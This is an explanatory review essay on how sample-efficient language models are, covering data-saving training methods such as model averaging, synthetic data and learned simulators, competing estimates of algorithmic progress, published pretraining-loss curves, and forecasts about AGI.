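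Running five models also takes five times as much compute as running one, but much of the extra compute is avoidable. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by eight averaged models of the same size, and it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving came from better tuning. A smaller batch size alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings.

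The largest saving so far comes from Slowrun, a public benchmark that allows 100 million tokens of web text and any amount of compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters in short cycles of two passes over the data. Each cycle starts with large updates, which push the model away from its previous solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new one. They saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle and trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. Finally, they averaged the copies' predictions, weighting each copy by how much it helped predict held-out text.

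After 256 passes, this matched what the benchmark's standard method would achieve with about 12 times as much text. For eight separately trained models with the same total number of passes, the figure was about 10 times. Increasing the passes to 960, nearly four times as much training, raised it only to 12.9 times, an improvement of less than 8%. The longest version processed 96 billion tokens to match a result for which the standard method would need about 1.3 billion tokens of text. Processing those 96 billion tokens takes at least 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 30 GPU-days, not counting the extra passes that each token makes through the middle of the network.

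The resulting models still learn poorly by human standards. They were trained on half as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood, and they correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science on which guessing scores 25%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person also sees and handles the things the questions are about, but a 13-fold reduction in data has clearly not produced a model that learns like a human.

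Another method is to train each model on both the ordinary text and a copy with random tokens blanked out, so that it can't rely on memorized details of the preceding passage. Xu and colleagues found that adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The method roughly doubles the compute because the model processes everything twice.

### Training on generated data

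A developer can also use compute to generate new training text from existing text. A LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered at length describes one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang et al., 2025). Yang and colleagues search the training text for pairs of documents on similar subjects and train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. They then run this model on the whole collection and add its output to the training text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, whereas this method gives the final model a way to learn how documents relate to one another.

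Yang and colleagues tested models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, a far larger scale than the other experiments here. With the same number of training tokens, using generated documents worked better than repeating the real text, and recovered up to about 60% of the gain in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. Gains shrink as text accumulates, and the first few-fold increase probably supplies much of the benefit, so this result doesn't amount to a 12-fold saving in text. The method also saves data by using extra compute for the search, for training the document writer and for writing the documents, which the comparison leaves out.

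Lee and colleagues (2026) seemed to have found a way to save both data and compute. Before training a model on language, they trained it on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each sequence followed a different random rule, which the model had to infer from the earlier steps to predict the later ones. In their largest experiment, 164 million tokens of this material lowered a language model's perplexity by 5.7%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The LessWrong essay presents the result as an example of saving both. It adds that the models learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and that the grids helped more than ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

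Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement. They then changed only the spread of the random values that the model's token representations start from. This improved the model trained without cellular automata by 9.0%, and training on them no longer helped.

They then tested cellular automata, nested brackets and a made-up language of definitions and references under a fixed compute budget, so training on this material left less compute for real text. None of it gave a lower loss than real text, even when the model had only 100 million tokens and trained on them repeatedly. A larger run, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, gave the same result.

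Cellular automata and brackets both still helped when models had 50 or 100 million tokens of real text and extra compute for the artificial material. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost their skill at the artificial task once language training began. Mixing the artificial material in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve their language. So the method saves some data at a child's scale but uses more compute. The claim that it saves both now looks like the result of a badly chosen starting point, and improving that starting point did save both.

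In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models without any real data. One model writes short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and a second model learns to predict the output. The first model earns a reward for programs that push the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. This discourages programs whose output is already easy to predict or is unpredictable noise. After a few hundred rounds, the first model was writing programs that produce Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences.

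The second model got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as compute increased, although it never trained on any. The researchers did use losses on real text and DNA to choose their settings. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. A simple hand-designed artificial grammar worked better on text and code.

Cowsik and colleagues separate two things that a model learns from text. One is general structure, such as copying, counting and nesting, which a computer can generate in any quantity. The other is information about the world, such as the name of a river or the meaning of a word, which compute alone can't produce. This limits every method in this group. People face the same limit, yet they learn from 200 million tokens of language plus whatever they see and do, so the amount of information a learner needs can't be the reason models train on trillions of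 tokens.

### Practicing in an imagined world

In reinforcement learning, the scarce data is experience of the task. A program can learn more from the same experience by building a model of its environment and practicing inside that model.

EfficientZero V2 (2024) does this for Atari video games. It learns to predict what will happen after each action, and before each move it uses those predictions to search a few promising sequences of actions. It also goes back over old games with its improved model and learns from them again. The usual test allows 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play. On a scale where 1 is human performance, its median score across the games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, according to the LessWrong essay. A few very high scores pull up the mean.

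The program still does badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward. Unlike a person, it doesn't start out knowing that keys open doors, so it has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Learning more from each experience doesn't help much if the program never reaches a reward.

Dreamer 4 (2025) applies the same idea to Minecraft, a game in which finding a diamond takes thousands of actions. It learned a simulator of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practiced inside the simulator. It was the first program to find diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it outperformed earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. Only 100 of the hours needed a record of which keys the player pressed, and the rest could be plain video. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, which is a lot of practice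 for one game.

Both programs use extra compute to learn from less real experience. For every real step, they make many predictions, run searches or play through imagined sequences. That is worthwhile for a robot that wears out or a car that might crash. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt with little compute, a developer may do better to run the real task again.

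Byrnes doubts that we can infer much about people from such results. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People take in little else while replaying a memory or thinking through a chess position, so their mental practice takes time away from new experience. On this view, neither simulated games nor repeated passes over a text are evidence that a program learns as a person does.

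His objection depends on how much the brain practices without our noticing. One commenter suggested that people run simulations mostly outside awareness and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. The model trained on Coral's recordings also relied on heavy replay, so the comparison depends heavily on how much replay the brain does, which nobody knows. The objection matters little to a developer who has more chips than data.

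### What the savings cost

The table sets the measured savings beside their cost in training compute. They come from different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Saving in text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better starting values or weight decay | Up to about 2-fold | Almost unchanged |
| Four passes instead of fresh text | Up to 4-fold | Unchanged |
| Random blanks in the text | 1.3-fold | About 2 times |
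| Five models averaged | 3.75-fold | About 80 passes over the text |
| Many saved copies averaged, *q0* | 12.9-fold | 960 passes over the text |
| Cellular automata first | None at equal compute | Unchanged |

Multiplying these savings together would count some of them twice, because the 12.9-fold figure already includes many passes, strong weight decay, a very large model and averaging. Taken at face value, that figure would reduce a 75,000-fold gap to about 5,800-fold.

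Researchers disagree about whether even that much would carry over to a frontier model. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for every method as text increased, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continues, their methods would reduce the text needed by the same factor at any scale, because they lower the constant in the scaling law without changing the exponent. Qin and colleagues expect the benefit of repetition to fade as models and collections of text grow. They tested more text, up to 30 billion fresh tokens, but smaller models, and their main search stopped at half the weight decay that Kim and colleagues found best for their largest models. Stronger weight decay might have made the repeats more useful. Frontier runs use hundreds of times more text than either group did, so both forecasts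 extrapolate far beyond their experiments.

The compute column shows a clearer pattern. The savings in text that need no extra compute come from fixing poor settings, and a developer can fix a setting only once. After that, each further saving has required more compute than the last. The LessWrong essay predicts that this will continue, since researchers take the gains that need the least compute first. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the brain uses a kind of learning that nobody has yet discovered, and a survey of known methods can't rule that out.

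### A conjecture about very large models

The writer Gwern proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that larger models might save both data and compute. The brain may learn well from little data because it is enormous relative to the amount it gets and changes its connections in very large steps. Developers could imitate this by training models with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of text, at a much higher learning rate than usual. The large steps would keep the model from settling on a solution that memorizes its data, and might eventually "catapult" it to one that generalizes as people do. Until then the model would perform badly, which could explain why nobody has found the effect by accident.

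This is a conjecture that Gwern labels "unlikely". The experiments with fixed text give it mixed support. Kim and colleagues found that very large models keep improving on little text when weight decay is strong enough. But the improvement leveled off, several smaller models did better than one large one, and the best learning rate for their larger models was a third of that for the smaller ones. None of their models had more than 1.4 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size Gwern has in mind.

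A first test would not need much chip time. One pass over 200 million tokens with a 5-trillion-parameter model takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 180 GPU-days at 40% utilization. At $50 per GPU-day, that is $9,000, and a hundred passes would cost $900,000. It would be harder to spread the model over enough chips to hold it, and then to find settings that work when the early results are expected to look like failure.

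## How fast training has become more efficient

Chips have been expensive and text cheap, so much of developers' research has aimed to save compute. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year. But these estimates mix gains from better learning methods with gains from better data and larger training runs, and many of the savings don't reduce the amount of text a model needs.

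### Least compute for a fixed capability

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a capability, such as a score on a benchmark, and track the least training compute that reaches it. If that falls from *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>2</sub> in *t* years, the annual gain is:

annual gain = (*C*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

For example, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2024. Five months after its release, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most benchmarks with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>:

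(3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>)<sup>12/5</sup> ≈ 350

The figure of 350 times a year overstates how fast training becomes more efficient, because Llama was an inefficient starting point and the figure extrapolates five months of progress to a full year.

Comparisons over several years are steadier. Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models, training efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

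### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The usual estimate is that training efficiency has historically improved threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their data covered only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023.

A later estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold. No single benchmark can track many years of progress, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho and Denain's group therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula:

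score = σ(*a* × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and *a* sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Measuring capability with one number loses some detail. Claude models, for instance, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images.

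The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the author drew a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median efficiency gain across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was nearly 60-fold.

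One reader objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, so the reader withdrew the objection. The reader also pointed out a problem that remains, which is that the gains at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold figure rests on less than seven months of data.

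Despite this, the reader and the author made similar forecasts. The reader expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and the author's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall per year, with a range of 2 to 200.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because other companies can train on the leader's outputs and already know the goal is reachable. The 16- to 60-fold range therefore describes how quickly they can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It is weak evidence of how much the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

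| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, Epoch AI | One benchmark, 2020–2025 | 2- to 5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including RL | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

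Missing compute figures add to the uncertainty. If analysts overestimate the compute used to train recent models, they underestimate progress, and Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that they have overestimated it. If the estimates for new models were four times too high and those for models two years older were correct, the calculated annual gain would be too low by a factor of two.

Parker Whitfill, another researcher, found a different weakness in one of Ho's papers. Its statistical model treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill argues that correcting this could change the estimated rate of progress substantially in either direction, and might make it as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other work.

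### Improvements that grow with scale

Some of the measured progress may come from running existing methods on more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and compared how the loss fell with compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, in bigger runs. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

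The total gain, extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, is over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from the Chinchilla correction of 2022, when developers learned to train smaller models on more text. Mixture-of-experts designs contributed about a factor of two. Five other changes, including better tokenizers and learning-rate schedules, together contributed less than a factor of 1.5.

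This makes "progress per year" a slippery quantity. Imagine that developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their runs. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Between Gundlach's two measurements, the Transformer's advantage grew as compute to the power of 0.42. If that continued at larger scales, its advantage would increase each year by a factor of:

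4.3<sup>0.42</sup> ≈ 1.8

Anyone comparing the new models with LSTMs would measure a 1.8-fold annual gain in efficiency, even though nobody had invented a new technique since 2018.

However, the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> operations depends on trends holding for five orders of magnitude beyond Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and at less than 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs. Their estimated rate also excludes gains from better data and reinforcement learning, which may explain why it is well below most of the others.

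The distortion is smaller when a developer compares this year's methods with last year's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can use the new methods to train a smaller model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

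Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation. Companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time, so the inflation should be modest. A real developer could test Davidson's guess by measuring its gains both ways.

### Less than tenfold since 2018?

Steven Byrnes gives a much lower estimate for one part of algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Excluding the Transformer, Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Other advances have made it practical to process long passages or kept chips busier. Byrnes thinks improvements in chip use matter a great deal but are limited, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit.

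This conflicts with a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that algorithmic progress ran at about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold (4<sup>7</sup>) over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. If its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software and also count all the new chips as growth in compute.

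As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small chatbot project. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests one way to divide it:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
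| Better data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Only improvements to the algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations. On these figures, compute efficiency improved 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, and data contributed more than the algorithm did. The factors are guesses that fit the total, so they show only that Byrnes's account is possible.

Byrnes raised the estimate for the learning algorithm from 3–5x to about 10x in response to readers' comments. Some readers suggested that Amodei's fourfold rate described only 2025 and that earlier progress was slower, but Byrnes doubts that this explains the difference. Another reader objected to leaving out reinforcement learning, because it lets a small model match a larger one that has only had pretraining. That objection is right if progress is measured by benchmark scores, and the effect of reinforcement learning helps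 explain why rates based on benchmarks are so much higher than 30% a year. Amodei also has access to internal results that Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, can't see.

### Better data or better algorithms

Dwarkesh Patel argues that better data drives most AI progress. He cites as evidence how easily companies catch up with the leaders. A follower can train on answers collected from the leading model without learning how the leader built it. The follower can also buy expert examples from the leader's suppliers.

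Epoch AI's newsletter also leans toward this view, citing an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite the text and add generated examples for the tasks they care about. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

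The newsletter also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the two would differ by a factor of about a million, far more than their design differences seem to explain. Better data could explain part of the gap. It could also explain why capabilities kept rising in the year before the newsletter appeared, even though training compute grew little. But some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' outputs, so better data may not be enough to explain it.

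Kaplan seems to disagree with Patel. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Whether that contradicts Patel depends on whether Kaplan counts better data as algorithmic progress, as researchers often do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data quality and training techniques along with better algorithms, because all three let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

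Anthropic's statements mostly contrast algorithms with compute. IT之家 reported, for example, that Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms, not just more compute. If the company's "algorithms" include everything except compute, both sides can be right, and filtering text or writing better tasks would count toward Kaplan's claim. If Kaplan means only changes to the model and the way it learns, the two claims conflict. An experiment could separate the effects by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data with the same compute, though only a few companies could afford to do this at frontier scale.

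### Saving compute without saving text

None of these rates measures how quickly models have become more sample-efficient. DeepSeek-V3 needed far less compute than Llama but almost as much text, because doing less arithmetic per token doesn't by itself help a model learn more from each token.

Training smaller models on more text reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had trained an older model, Gopher, with four times as many parameters on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla performed better.

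| Change | Compute for a given capability | Text for a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Lower | Little change |
| Chinchilla correction | Lower | Higher |
| Filtering out poor text | Lower | Lower |
| Training on another model's answers | Lower, apart from the teacher's | Lower, apart from the teacher's |
| Averaging several models | Higher | Lower |

Filtering and copying reduce the number of tokens that the final model trains on, but the way it learns may be no better than before. Filtering selects better training data for the model, while copying lets it benefit from a teacher model that has already trained on trillions of tokens.

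Training datasets kept growing as compute efficiency improved, from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to about 15 trillion for Llama. If a tenfold annual gain in compute efficiency were also a gain in sample efficiency, it would close the 75,000-fold gap between models and people in about five years. The growth in training data suggests otherwise, but it partly reflects the pursuit of better models, so it doesn't prove that sample efficiency stood still. To measure sample efficiency, a researcher would have to fix a capability and track how the minimum amount of text needed to reach it changes.

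### What the loss curves show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve.

OpenAI's figures measure how well 13 models predict code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

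Capabilities still improved quickly during the slow period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

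Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, show the same separation between individual models:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

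The sudden drop in 2026 may reflect a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved its problems, it could apply the research accumulated in that time and a large stock of unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, it would be a mistake to extend the steep part of the curve into the future.

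METR has also tried to explain why the loss broke its trend while broad measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model can gain a lot by reasoning at length, and this gain can't be measured by a test of next-token prediction alone. METR presents the idea as a research note, which has been checked less than its usual reports.

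Some of the drop could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code dataset is small. It also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the curve corrects for that.

Differences in tokenizers also make comparisons between companies unreliable. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. A model that uses 1.3 tokens per word would have a loss of 0.92 per token, and one that uses 1.7 would have 0.71, so the second would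 wrongly appear much better. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves are therefore comparable.

Neither curve gives a rate of algorithmic progress, because more compute also lowers the loss. An outsider would need each model's training compute to calculate that rate, but companies usually keep it secret. Calculating sample efficiency would also require the number of training tokens.

### If compute grows more slowly

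If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a slowdown in chip supply would delay capabilities in two ways, by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing the research that makes them more efficient. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled both effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability.

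In the model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that the two growth rates must be proportional:

growth rate of time horizon = *k* × growth rate of compute

Here *k* is a constant, and the growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth slowed from 4.3-fold to twofold a year, its growth rate would fall to 48% of its former value (ln 2 ÷ ln 4.3). The doubling time of the time horizon, which Ho and colleagues put at around five months, would then increase to about ten and a half months. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute and found that AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than extending the trend implies.

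The delay is so long because, in the model, algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. This assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The largest improvements Gundlach found have their full effect only in large training runs, which supports some dependence on compute. But if much of the progress comes from expert data, developers could keep buying that data while adding fewer new chips.

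Claude kept improving while most of Anthropic's training runs stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but this isn't clear evidence against the model. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers could run many more experiments even if the final runs stayed small. Claude's progress therefore doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without more chips.

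## What inefficient learning implies for forecasts

Current models need vastly more text than people do, and nobody has measured how fast that gap is closing. Forecasters who accept both points still disagree about what comes next. Some expect a single discovery to produce a sudden jump in capability. Some think AI can't match people until someone finds a better way for it to learn, and some think companies can automate much office work without one. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do nearly any mental task a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI that does nearly all of them much better.

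### A missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a far better learning algorithm must exist because the brain runs one:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere and starts from random connections.
2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the genome has room for it. Yet it lets people learn farming, physics or how to steer an unfamiliar robot without anyone redesigning the brain for each task.
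3. Language models use a different kind of algorithm. Byrnes expects that they will never, for example, found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help.
4. The brain does so little arithmetic that one gaming GPU could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train it from scratch.
5. Once the new algorithm does anything impressive, researchers would need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence.

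A small team could therefore go from an obscure prototype to superintelligence before the rest of the world had time to react. By Byrnes's count, the same advance takes millions of person-years in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes bases his low compute estimate mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, so his forecast depends much more on how much arithmetic the brain does than on the data gap. The table shows the cost of repeating 20 years of that arithmetic on rented H100s, at 40% utilization and $50 per GPU-day.

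| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Operations in 20 years | GPU-days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup>, low end of Carlsmith's range | 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 185 | $9,300 |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, Byrnes's upper limit | 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1,850 | $93,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup>, Carlsmith's central figure | 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18,500 | $930,000 |
| 10<sup>17</sup>, high end of Carlsmith's range | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.85 million | $93 million |

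At Byrnes's upper limit, the chips would cost about as much as an expensive car. A small company could still afford them at Carlsmith's central estimate, and such a run would be limited to well-funded developers only at the highest estimate. Byrnes expects the compute needed to be lower than his upper limit implies, at about a thousandth of that used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which would take a gaming GPU about 80 days at full speed.

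These cost estimates assume that a GPU would need no more operations than the brain and that many chips could share the work. A learner that has to act, see what happens and then act again might need years of practice no matter how many chips it had.

An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs rarely come so late, but gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. That example is out of date, because a proof was found with AI in November 2026, but it still supports his point, because the proof came 167 years after Riemann published the conjecture.

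The proof is a bigger problem for another of Byrnes's predictions. He expects language models to help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way that Google or PyTorch, a standard programming library, already helps them. But if AI can help find a proof that had long eluded mathematicians, it might also help find a better learning algorithm. In that case, the discovery would probably come from a company with the best models and plenty of chips rather than from a small team working alone.

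### Why a missing algorithm could mean delay

Yarrow Bouchard also thinks current AI lacks something fundamental, but puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data. A large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify, because the world keeps changing and a slow learner can't keep up.

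Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Bouchard compares its 60,000 years of self-play with a generous 23 years of practice for a professional, and calculates that people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. With the lower estimate of 13,300 years of self-play, the factor is still about 580. AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training ended. Some top players suspect that its win rate leveled off because the few people good enough to face it played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

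Bouchard argues that more chips and data can't make up for slow learning. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning that developers have already done would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. For many skills, developers also have no data to scale. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, because their patients need privacy.

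Ord's figure would fall if training became more efficient, and recent results have made another part of the case out of date. In late 2025, Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced one correct and original idea in any scientific or academic field. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to see that as a lasting limit on AI. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so success there is weak evidence that a model could become a good therapist.

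The lack of a known way to close the gap is also weak evidence about when someone will find one. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, for example, became central to frontier training within about a year. Bouchard accepts that the necessary ideas could arrive soon but sees no particular reason to expect them to.

The two forecasts are closer on dates than they first appear. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that AGI would take another 5 to 25 years, so most of his range falls after 2032. The forecasts differ more on how much warning there would be, since Byrnes, unlike Bouchard, expects a very abrupt change.

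### Known methods at a higher price

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered rejects the premise he shares with Bouchard. It attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and to developers having had little reason to use less text. The essay argues that researchers already know roughly how to close the rest, through methods such as practicing in a learned simulator, replaying old experience and generating new training text. Most of these methods save data by using more compute.

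The essay argues similarly that the brain's rule for adjusting its connections is unlikely to work better on GPUs than backpropagation, the method used to train language models. Backpropagation carries error signals back through the whole network in a coordinated way. The brain almost certainly does something else, because neurons have to work with local, noisy signals. Its rule evolved to cope with that constraint, which GPUs don't have. The biologically realistic rules tried so far have not matched backpropagation on large models.

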